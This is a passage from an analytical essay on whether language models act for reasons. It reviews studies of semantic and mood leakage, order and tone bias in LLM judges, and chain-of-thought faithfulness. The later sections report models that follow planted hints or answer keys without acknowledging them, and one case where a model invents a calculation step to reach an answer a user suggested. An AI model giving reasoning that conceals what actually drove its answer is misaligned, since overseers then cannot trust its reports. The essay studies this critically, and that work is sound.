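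These models tended to repeat the same pronoun for both people, whereas a careful writer might avoid doing so to distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues didn't test people on the task, so we don't know how much better human readers would do.

It is usually unclear why a prompt mentions a word, but in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) stated the purpose in the prompt. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and picked the one whose author had been given that word. No story contained its secret word, but for five of the seven models tested, the second model was right between 64% and 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Given the secret word "lighthouse", Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening and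 polishes a great lens.

The prompt mentioned the word only to keep it out of the story, so a model that responded to that purpose would have written about something else.

The remaining two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below chance, at 42% and 45%. Their stories resembled the secret word less than other stories did. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every theme associated with the word, most of them scored far below chance. Asked to hide "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at ninety miles an hour. The word still affects the story, but this may be a proper response to the instruction, since one way to hide a theme is to write about its opposite. A word can therefore detectably affect a story without working by association alone.

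The weak-evidence objection probably explains some of the leakage in short stories and in prompts about a single person, but it does not explain the hurt ankle or lighthouse examples.

### Leaking moods

Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, describe a related effect they call expression leakage, in which an irrelevant sentence changes the answer's emotional tone but not its topic. One of their prompts reads "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". A program that rates emotional tone then checks whether the continuation is gloomier than it would have been without the sentence about the keys. In 12 small models, the answer moved towards the mood of the added sentence in 61% to 82% of cases, and bad moods leaked more than good ones. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information did not consistently reduce the effect.

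The weak-evidence objection is stronger here. After a sentence about an angry phone call, one model continued "The painting reveals" with a dark secret about the woman's husband. Most storytellers would also connect the call with the painting, because stories rarely change mood without a cause. The lost keys are a better example of association alone, because "I" and "she" are different people.

It is also hard to be sure that a sentence is irrelevant. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant anecdotes before moral questions. After an unpleasant anecdote, a small Llama model became 30 percentage points less likely to choose a clearly better action. Much of this drop came from adding any anecdote at all, because across the models, unpleasant anecdotes lowered the figure by at most 9 points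 more than neutral ones.

In one case, the anecdote involved a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness, and the model's written reasoning treated this as evidence, suggesting that it might have put the person in a bad mood. A bad mood is relevant to what the person will do, but not to what they should do. Shaw and colleagues accept that moral irrelevance is subjective and that they can't establish it for every purpose.

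### Do larger models leak less?

The evidence is mixed on whether leakage disappears as models improve. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) compared four models from the Qwen family, with between half a billion and seven billion parameters. The smallest generally leaked least, but it also tended to give the same answer whatever the prompt. For example, it mentioned a tree in the yard whether the house was described as black, green, brown or orange. A model whose answers don't depend on the prompt can't respond to reasons, even though it doesn't leak. The second-largest model often had the highest leakage score, largely because it repeated words from the prompt, such as by putting tangerine orange candles on a tangerine orange cake.

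Holtzman and West found a sharper rise. Secrets did not leak from Llama models with three and eight billion parameters, but the guesser was right 84% of the time for one with 70 billion. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, showed three Claude models a few numbers with strong cultural associations, then asked them to choose guests for a dinner party. The two more capable models' guest lists shifted towards darker figures, but the smallest model's did not. Lucky numbers also had some of this effect, so the odd format of the prompt may be partly responsible.

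The effect of mood, by contrast, seems to weaken as models get larger. On Köprü and colleagues' automatically assembled prompts, expression leakage in the instruction-tuned Llama models fell from 80% at one billion parameters to 66% at eight billion. But in the base Llama models, on prompts written by people, leakage hardly changed with size.

The effect of training models to follow instructions is no clearer. Gonen and colleagues found that it increased leakage in Llama models. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) measured a simpler effect, how much more readily a model produces a word after seeing it. This effect was weaker in instruction-tuned models than in base models. In the Qwen family, it also shrank with model size in the instruction-tuned models but grew with size in the base models. The two studies used different measures and mostly different models, so their results don't necessarily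 conflict.

These results make some sense if leakage and understanding depend on the same abilities. A larger model has learned more associations and makes more use of its prompt, so an irrelevant word has more ways to affect the answer. But the larger model is also better able to recognise that the word is irrelevant. Which effect matters more may vary with the task.

### From koalas to medical advice

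The prompt doesn't determine what Michael likes to eat, so an association has few other influences to compete with. Holtzman and West suggest that a word affects the choice between options that the model rates about equally. The leakage vanished when they asked for short jokes instead of stories, because the models repeated stock jokes. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. A question about amoxicillin has a right answer, and a patient's allergy is a strong reason for it, so the word "allergic" may have less influence by association alone.

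Models can also treat independent facts as independent when the prompt explains how they are related. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) described small causal systems to more than 20 models, in which either of two independent causes could produce an effect. People who learn that one cause is present tend to change their estimate of the other, even when they know nothing about the effect. Most of the models did not make this mistake. Adding irrelevant text made their judgements less consistent, but reasoning step by step helped many of them.

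Association influences people too. Psychologists call it priming when one word makes a related word come to mind more easily, and *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) cites evidence that language models are at least as susceptible to it as people are. People still act for reasons despite priming, so a model's susceptibility to it doesn't rule out that the model is responding to a patient's allergy.

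Assistants that remember their users provide a more realistic setting. According to *OP-Bench* (2026), their memory systems often retrieve stored facts that have nothing to do with the question, and the models then attend more to these facts than to the question. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user who likes a lively home full of people asks for help with a moody cat. The stored preference made words like "reunion" much more probable in the answer. The paper treats the preference as irrelevant, but a house full of guests could well be upsetting the cat.

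Chen and colleagues kept their prompts short because many words in a longer text could affect the answer, and it would be hard to tell which ones had. A patient's notes are that kind of text. Most of the evidence also comes from small open models. Holtzman and West and Abram tested more capable ones, but only on stories, jokes, essays and guest lists. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

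## What if order or tone decides the answer?

Developers often use one language model to judge the work of others. The judge picks the better of two answers and explains its choice, for example by saying that the first is clearer. If it would have picked the other answer with their order reversed, that explanation looks doubtful. Researchers call a judge's tendency to be swayed by order position bias. The studies of word association mostly used small models and open-ended prompts, but studies of order have tested much stronger models on questions where one option really is better.

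### Three ways order can matter

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient should have amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, or doxycycline, which is not. The model recommends doxycycline, citing the patient's penicillin allergy. The doctor then rearranges the prompt without changing any facts, and the model recommends amoxicillin.

One explanation is that the model favours whichever drug the doctor names second. If so, it would have recommended doxycycline even to a patient with no allergies. The allergy it cited as its reason would be idle, meaning that it made no difference to the choice.

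Order might instead determine whether the model detects the allergy. The model may use the allergy when it appears on the first line of a long note but miss it in the middle of page four. The recommendation then depends on the order, but the allergy can still be the reason for it. We would say the same of a doctor who reads the first page carefully and skims the fourth.

Order might also change how much weight the model gives the allergy. Suppose the note adds that the patient took amoxicillin last year without a reaction, and the model considers both facts but gives more weight to whichever comes first. Although this is a poor way to weigh evidence, the allergy can still be a reason for the answer, just as people who trust their first impressions too much still act on them. But if order reduced its weight to zero, the allergy would no longer be a reason.

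The allergy is clearly idle only if the model would have made the same choice without it. We can't test this by rearranging the prompt, because the recommendation changes in all three cases.

### Separating order from chance

Models also change their verdicts when the options stay the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models make each of 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict, and for one model on one question, 56% did. Yagubyan varied the order between trials, so position may explain some of these changes. But a study that swaps two answers once and counts the changed verdicts will probably attribute some chance changes to order.

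In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) dealt with this by sending every original prompt twice. They tested five language models from 2026, two from 2024, and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each permitted option and writes no text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose, and they are much cheaper to run.

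The pairs of answers came from an existing benchmark, CALM. For 533 maths and science questions, GPT-4-Turbo had written two answers that both reached the correct result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. Another 439 requests, ranging from coding to role play, each came with two responses, one marked as preferred and one as rejected in a public dataset. Lukassen and colleagues changed one thing at a time. For example, they swapped the order of the answers, or used versions in which GPT-4-Turbo had given one answer an emotional tone, an invented citation or padding. Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts, with instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.

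Their measure, which they call the excess, is a simple subtraction:

excess = share of verdicts that change after the alteration − share that change on resending the original prompt

For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when given the same request from the second set again, and about 15% when the answers swapped places. The difference, its excess for position, is about 6 verdicts in 100.

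The excess can understate an effect, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the alteration caused. Suppose resending changes 10 verdicts in 100 and the alteration alone would change 20. If the two act independently, they will cancel out on about 2 prompts, leaving 26 changed verdicts. The excess is then 26 minus 10, or 16, rather than 20. The excess never overstates the effect, as long as chance changes verdicts on altered prompts as often as on repeated ones. Lukassen and colleagues speak of a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 verdicts in 100.

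The excess measures counterfactual dependence in a system whose outputs vary by chance. It describes how verdicts change but doesn't explain why, as Lukassen and colleagues say of their own results.

### Which cues still change verdicts?

The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts, as a range where it covers several judges.

| Change to the prompt | Five 2026 judges | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Eight typed decision models |
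|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 1–6 | 21 | 37 | 8–24 |
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 29–38 | 30 | 17 | 24–39 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 26–35 | 14 | 7 | 8–38 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 9–32 | 12 | 13 | 8–18 |
| Padding on the better answer | 10–19 | 4 | 7 | 2–14 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 0–3 | 2 | 16 | 0–10 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 1–6 | 3 | 15 | 3–27 |

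Position bias has almost vanished from the 2026 judges, and none of them reaches the threshold for a bias. Both 2024 judges received the same instruction to ignore the order but still changed a fifth or more of their verdicts. The improvement is recent. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a comparison of judges on a set of summaries, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs when the summaries swapped places. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one.

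All eight typed decision models still have a position bias. The evidence is mixed on whether a judge needs to write out a comparison to avoid it. Qwen3.8-27B, which explains its verdicts, has an excess of 6, while two typed decision models built from it have excesses of 8 and 14. Retraining and the different form of the request could account for the difference just as well as the missing explanation. A user can remove the bias by asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities.

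Telling the language-model judges that a majority prefers one answer now has little effect on their verdicts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that popularity is no measure of accuracy. Over the whole test, the claim changed about 6 in 100 of its verdicts, beyond the changes expected by chance. A note saying that one of the assistants loves pasta also had little effect on most judges, but it changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts enough to count as a bias.

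Tone, by contrast, still has a large effect, almost entirely when the better answer is the one rewritten in an emotional tone. Making the better answer cheerful changed 44% of the typical 2026 judge's verdicts, and making it angry changed 80%. The typical judge picked the better answer 97% of the time before the rewriting and 30% of the time after it. Rewriting the worse answer hardly changed accuracy, because the judge already preferred the better one.

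### Can tone be a reason?

Unlike position, tone can be part of an answer's quality, so a verdict that changes with tone may still be based on quality. One angry version begins with the question of whether the answer really has to be spelled out. The judge's instructions mention helpfulness, and most people would find that reply less helpful than a polite one.

In addition, both answers to each maths or science question were correct and differed only in clarity and coherence. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone can easily make it less clear or coherent, which removes its advantage. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this, and another of their results fits it. Differences between prompts account for 90% of the variation in which verdicts tone changes, so some emotional versions changed the verdict of nearly every language-model judge and others of almost none. If tone alone were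 responsible, we might expect a more even effect. So I would not treat all of these changes as errors.

The 2026 judges mark down answers with citations. The typical judge's accuracy falls from 67% to 31% when the citation is on the better answer and rises to 89% when it is on the worse one. But the citations are fake, and some are absurd, such as one in which Nelson Mandela comments on the last step in the life cycle of a nesting bird. Marking an answer down for a made-up quotation may be good judgement, and only a test with real sources could show whether the judges also mark down answers that cite those.

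The effect of padding has reversed since 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, so padding the worse answer cut its accuracy from 86% to 72%. The 2026 judges penalize padding, so padding the better answer cuts the typical judge's accuracy from 97% to 85%. Their instructions were to disregard length, but the padding also repeats points without adding information, which is a fault in an explanation of any length.

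Whether these verdicts involve deviant causal chains depends on what the judges cite. A judge that marks down an angry answer for being rude has cited the cause of its verdict. If it instead cites a lack of detail, and the answer does lack detail, the cited fact supports the verdict but may not have helped cause it. Lukassen and colleagues count verdicts but do not compare them with the judges' explanations.

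### Breaking the reasoning but keeping the conclusion

One of their tests instead checks whether a judge reacts when it should. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer so that its reasoning became nonsense but its conclusion stayed the same. This made the other answer the better one, so the judge should have changed its verdict. The measure counts the verdicts that stayed the same, again with a correction for chance.

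The 2026 judges did well. They changed 89% to 97% of their verdicts, and after the correction they overlooked the broken reasoning in only 2% to 10% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked it in 35% of cases, but GPT-4o did so in only 1%, so the ability to notice it is not new.

The test can't show that the judges' verdicts rest on how well the reasoning supports the conclusion, though its outcome might suggest this. Even before the change, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, so a judge that looked only at conclusions would have had no basis for preferring either. The judges must already have been responding to something else in the text, which could have been style.

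The broken reasoning is also very strange. The original answer to one question works out the price of a pen from the prices of a book and a magazine. The new version refers to "quantum shopping", unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge could reject this for its vocabulary without following the steps. An angry tone, which is not supposed to affect the logic, changed 80% of the typical 2026 judge's verdicts, compared with 93% for broken reasoning. A fairer test would change one step and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

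### Tampered ML: one flaw, two orders

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) made changes of this kind to plans for machine learning experiments. They described experiments from published papers in about a thousand words each. A language model then introduced a single flaw into each description, typically by changing about 2% of the text. For example, the altered plan might tune one method more than its rival, or use a measure that doesn't match the claim. Other models had to pick the sounder plan from each pair of original and altered versions. Each model was given all 1,858 pairs in both orders.

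Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original plan about 66% of the time, counting each order separately, but it chose the original in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. Random guessing would score 50% and 25%, while a model that always picked the first plan would score 50% and 0%. So the flaw often made a difference to Opus 4.6, but for 871 pairs, nearly half, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. When the models chose the original plan in only one order, it was usually the order that put the original first.

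The stronger Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs, and order affected its answers less. The benchmark may exaggerate the effect of order, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had solved in both orders. They also estimate, from a check by human experts, that about 14% of the pairs are invalid. For most of the pairs they rejected, the experts agreed that the change altered the method but not that it clearly made the experiment worse.

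Ebadian and colleagues then asked whether a model that was right in only one order had been right by luck. They had Claude Opus 4.7 compare a description of each planted flaw with the model's reasoning from the order it got right. A full match had to identify the altered detail, say how it differed and explain correctly why it was a problem. Of the 871 rationales from Opus 4.6, 801 (92%) were full matches. The other 70 criticised the right detail for a different reason.

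### Was the flaw the reason?

If we accept these rationales, the flaw was the reason for the choice and order was a background condition. A proofreader who catches a misspelling in the morning might have missed it after lunch. The correction depends on both the time of day and the misspelling, but only the misspelling is the proofreader's reason. In the same way, reading the sound plan first might give a model a standard that makes the flaw easier to notice. Ebadian and colleagues similarly suggest that reading the flawed plan first distorts how the model judges the original, but they have no firm explanation.

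However, a rationale that names the flaw does not prove that the flaw caused the model's choice. The two plans are almost identical apart from the altered detail. If Opus 4.6 simply leaned towards the first plan and then looked for an argument against the flawed second one, the planted flaw would usually be the obvious objection. A preference for the first plan also predicts the same pattern of choices, with success when the original comes first and failure when it comes second.

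This explanation becomes more plausible when a model contradicts itself about the same detail after the order changes. In an example from the study, a model saw the original plan first and said that the other plan's way of excluding certain failures "raises a red flag". When the order was reversed, it praised the same exclusion for isolating exactly the interaction that the experiment was about. The model noticed the exclusion both times, so order did not work by hiding it. A change in weight alone doesn't explain the contradiction either, because the same detail went from a fault to a merit. The simplest explanation is that the model found arguments for a choice it was already inclined to make. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

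Other results suggest that the flaw itself influences the models' choices. When models scored each plan alone, from 0 to 100, order could not affect the result. Every model did worse than in the comparisons, but Opus 4.6 dropped only about 4 percentage points and still favoured the original at a rate well above chance.

Even on pairs that the Opus models got right in both orders, they tended to be less confident and to reason for longer when the original came second. We would expect this if that order made the flaw harder to recognise or weigh.

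Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better on 896 of the harder pairs when told that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when told its type. Ebadian and colleagues take this to show that models often notice a problem but give it too little weight. But naming the type of flaw also helps a model find it, so the result is equally consistent with models failing to notice the problem.

The 871 cases probably include all of these. Some will also be due to chance, since each model judged each pair only once in each order. To find out whether a particular flaw was idle, we would have to take it out, keep the order the same and see whether the model still preferred the first plan.

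### When order changes a reason's weight

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) isolates weight more clearly. It placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and filled the other places with neutral text. In four models, the evidence changed the stated probability more when it came first. It still had an effect later in the list, though a smaller one on average, so order seems to have changed how much weight the models gave to evidence they were using. The models might also have read later items less carefully, which would produce the same results.

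*Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) tested models on an image and a description that contradicted each other. The models tended to follow the image more often when it came after the text. Between 89% and 145% of this order effect remained even when they were told to trust the image if the two conflicted, which should have made the order irrelevant.

A model can also give options gradually less weight the later they appear in a list. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave small open models up to 160 options with one correct answer. They first found the wrong option that a model ranked highest, then inserted the correct answer at different points in the list. The later the correct answer came, the less probability the model gave it and the more often the model still chose the wrong option. With 160 options, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points when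 they either shuffled the options several times and combined the results or divided the options into small groups.

Within a single task, order can affect both what a model notices and how it weighs what it notices. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it reasoned at length first. Without that reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of cases and left out the most relevant document in 28%. The remaining cases had no clear explanation. Not all of these mistakes were due to order, but they show that a model can overlook a good reason, or find it and still mishandle it.

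### Capable models and close calls

The effect of order varies greatly between models. Li and colleagues also gave models multiple-choice exam questions and moved the correct answer from A to D. The accuracy of the very small Qwen3-1.7B varied by 57 percentage points when it was given five worked examples and had to answer immediately. Asking it to think step by step, without the examples, reduced the range to 5 points. For GPT-5.2, the range was at most 4 points in most English tests but reached 21 points in Chinese. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasoned at length.

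Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the answer choices in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. After shuffling, each of the six stronger models changed between right and wrong on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions. Two small models did so on 25% to 30%, but about as many of their answers improved as got worse. Ku attributes the small models' changes to chance rather than position. This explanation is supported by two other findings. Ku found no significant preference for any letter, and the small models often gave different answers when asked the same question five times. The balance between gains and losses isn't enough evidence on its own, because a model that always chose A would also gain about as many correct answers as it lost.

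Long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because order still affected the models in *Tampered ML*, which also reasoned at length. The difficulty of the comparison seems to matter too. The stronger models in Ku's study answered at least 93% of the questions correctly, so few were hard for them. Telling two nearly identical research plans apart is much harder.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested whether order affects a model's choice more when the two options are close. They asked models which of two school texts was easier to understand and used teachers' ratings to measure how much the texts differed in difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of the most distant ones.

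A standard model of comparisons, which Brocai and Becker also use, explains why. Each text has a strength *θ*, and we can add a term *b* for the advantage of coming first:

*P*(judge prefers A, shown first) = *σ*(*θ*<sub>A</sub> − *θ*<sub>B</sub> + *b*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Suppose *b* is 1. If the texts are equally good, the judge prefers A 73% of the time when A comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. If A is stronger by 4, the figures are 99% and 95%. The same small push usually decides the first comparison but hardly affects the second. The probabilities from the typed decision models show a similar pattern. The alterations changed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9. These figures exclude emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts.

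However, one value of *b* per model would be too simple. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent about the school texts, it favoured the first one 97% of the time, but with student essays it favoured the second just as strongly.

The formula also shows how order can decide a verdict even when the text's merits affect it too. If the judge's stated reason for choosing A is that A uses short sentences, those sentences may really have raised its rating of A, and without them B might have won despite coming second. But B may have had equally good features, which the judge would have cited if B had come first. The short sentences would then explain why the judge rated A highly, but not why it chose A over B.

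## Does the written reasoning show which reason moved the model?

When a model explains a verdict after giving it, the explanation may only justify the verdict, which was the worry about the rationales in *Tampered ML*. Reasoning written before the answer seems to be better evidence because every token of the answer depends on the preceding text, but that text can influence the answer without describing how the model reached it. Researchers call reasoning faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the answer.

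### Four conditions for faithfulness

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, hold that faithful reasoning is a simplified but correct causal model of the computation behind the answer. They split this into four conditions:

1. Causal relevance: each step matters. If we can replace a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
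2. Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else, such as an ulterior motive.
3. Completeness: the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the conclusion, though it needn't describe every internal computation.
4. Soundness: the steps meet the standards of good reasoning, such as those of logic or law.

Their example is a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model works out that the third side is 13 cm and gives the perimeter as 30 cm. If somebody adds a line to the prompt that gives the perimeter as 32 cm, and the model copies that figure without saying so, the steps about the sides no longer explain its answer.

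Soundness doesn't fit well with the other three conditions, because an accurate record of a fallacy is surely faithful to what happened. Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

Models can fail to meet the other conditions on easy tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by something like looking up the sum of two numbers of about that size, but when asked for its method, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues regard such an account as incomplete rather than false, and worry more about researchers who take the written reasoning at face value. In their survey of recent work on chains of thought, 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on the reasoning as a true account of the model's computation.

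A model can pass tests of relevance and dependence even if its reasons work by association. In the penicillin case, suppose the model writes that the patient is allergic to penicillin, that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and that the patient should therefore avoid it. If we change both the note and the first step to state that the patient tolerates penicillin, the model approves the drug. So the allergy does cause the refusal, and it appears in the written reasoning. But a habit of refusing whenever an allergy comes up would give the same result.

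Negating the second step would expose that habit, because the model would refuse even after reading that amoxicillin is not a penicillin. But the test would miss a slightly more complex habit, in which the model also tends to approve a drug when the words "is not" come just before its answer. Negating the second step would then reverse the advice, although the model never combined the two facts. Barez and colleagues' full definition excludes this case because it requires the reasoning to describe correctly how the causes relate to one another. Editing one step at a time doesn't establish whether the reasoning does so.

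People also can't reliably tell, by reading a model's reasoning, which earlier sentences a later one depends on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from two models' solutions to school maths problems and had the models rewrite a later sentence. They then asked 80 people which of four deletions had changed the later sentence. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

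In one problem, the later sentence gave the length of a sprint as 60 metres. It changed when the researchers deleted "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which is no reason to believe that a sprint is 60 metres long. Deleting an earlier statement of the length, which is a reason, did not change it, probably because the question also gives the length. So the low scores may partly reflect how often the influences on a sentence are not reasons for it.

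Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found something similar in harder maths problems. They restarted a model's reasoning 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answer more than calculations did, because earlier sentences had often already determined what the model would calculate. A calculation can be the reason for an answer and still make little difference in this test, since the model would have done it anyway.

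### Planting a hint

Completeness is difficult to test if we don't know what caused the answer, so researchers plant a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint:

acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted option

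Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for the new question, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Such biases cut accuracy by as much as 36% across a set of tasks.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and leaked code for grading the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models without training in long reasoning probably acknowledge hints less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used different hints and found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59%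 of the time, but the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 only 7%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found that the rate at which they acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that presented an option as their own earlier answer.

Anthropic had reported that such tests no longer worked on its newer models because those models hardly used the hints. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (Redwood Research, 2026) tried the six hints on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, and found that every model still followed some of them. The models followed wrong hints less often than correct ones, but acknowledged the wrong ones more often. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints unusually often and rarely mentioned them. However, many of the newer models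 show only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit a mention of the hint that was in the original.

Some of the apparent progress in faithfulness since 2025 may come from changes in how it is measured. Redwood Research found DeepSeek-R1 far more faithful than Chen's team had, but only when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the transcripts. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged them, the result was close to that of Chen's team.

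In one disputed transcript, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about whether a court would hear evidence of an earlier oral price. Without a hint, it had got the question wrong. When the metadata contained an answer key pointing to (B), it worked through the relevant rule of contract law, arrived at (B) and added that the metadata confirmed this. It also wrote that it should align with the key. Claude 3 Opus concluded that the answer depended on the key, while Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the legal analysis was enough. The transcript supports either reading because it contains both considerations and doesn't show which one moved the model.

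The choice of cases also affects the results. The acknowledgement rate leaves out hints that only strengthened the answer a model would have given anyway. Some other tests of faithfulness count only correct answers. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how often a model's answer to an arithmetic problem changed appropriately after an edit. Counting only the problems that GLM-5.3 had originally solved raised its score by 7.4 percentage points.

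Models also rationalise without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes whichever way it was asked to compare the release dates of two films, and so contradicted itself. It may have leaned towards "yes" and then written reasoning to match.

### Does silence mean unfaithfulness?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything in a computation spread across a whole network, so leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the account false.

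They first checked whether models would mention a hint if given more chances. They generated 128 chains of thought for each question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If *n* chains did so and *c* of them mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions it is:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*

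When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this figure came close to 0.9 for the small model Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its chains would reach 0.9 with 16 chains, and a user normally sees only one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if faithful chains were just luck, the figure should rise similarly for every kind of hint, whereas in the small models it hardly rose for metadata or visual markers. This is weak evidence, because the figure stays flat whenever mentions are very rare, whatever the reason.

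Their second argument is better. They separated the effect that a hint has through the written reasoning from the effect that it has directly, by mixing prompts and reasoning from different runs:

direct effect = *P*(hinted answer | hinted prompt, original reasoning) − *P*(hinted answer | original prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *P*(hinted answer | original prompt, hinted reasoning) − *P*(hinted answer | original prompt, original reasoning)

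Here "hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, in cases where it didn't mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the average indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models and all three question sets, so some of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. When the hint was metadata, the direct effect was generally larger.

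*Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* offers a plausible explanation for why the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint. A model often writes down an intermediate result, such as a converted number, because it will need it later. It can leave out the hint because later steps don't depend on having it written down.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They also point out that a high acknowledgement rate wouldn't show that the other steps in the reasoning had any effect.

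The indirect effect shows that the written reasoning affects the answer, but not that the considerations in it were the model's reasons. If a hint leads a model to write a one-sided case for (A), that case will make (A) more probable, even if a hint toward (B) would have led the model to write an equally one-sided case for (B).

### A step chosen to fit the answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and got 4.

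The researchers traced the 0.8 with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features inside the model influence one another. The model had taken the 4 from the user's hint and divided it by the 5 that it was about to multiply by. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, the model wrote different steps that led to the new answer. But when the problem was the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it got the root right whatever the user suggested.

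With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. But this is luck, because the model would have written a different number if the user had suggested a different answer.

The written step supports the answer, since five times 0.8 is 4. It probably also helps produce the answer. If we changed the 0.8 to 0.6 before the model multiplied, it would presumably write 3. But the model chose 0.8 because it led to 4. An accountant whose boss wants a profit of four million might similarly adjust an estimated cost until the profit comes to four million. The reported profit depends on that estimate, but the estimate isn't the accountant's reason for reporting four million.

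The climber doesn't control the last step, but here the answer follows the written number as closely as Peacocke and Bishop would want a movement to follow an intention. The fault is in the earlier step, where the number depends on the answer suggested in the hint instead of on the angle. The fault therefore shows up when the hint is edited, but not when the number is.

The same fault would be harder to find in the penicillin case, because amoxicillin is a penicillin whatever the model recommends. The model would write that sentence whether it was still working out what to advise or had already settled on refusing and was justifying that decision.

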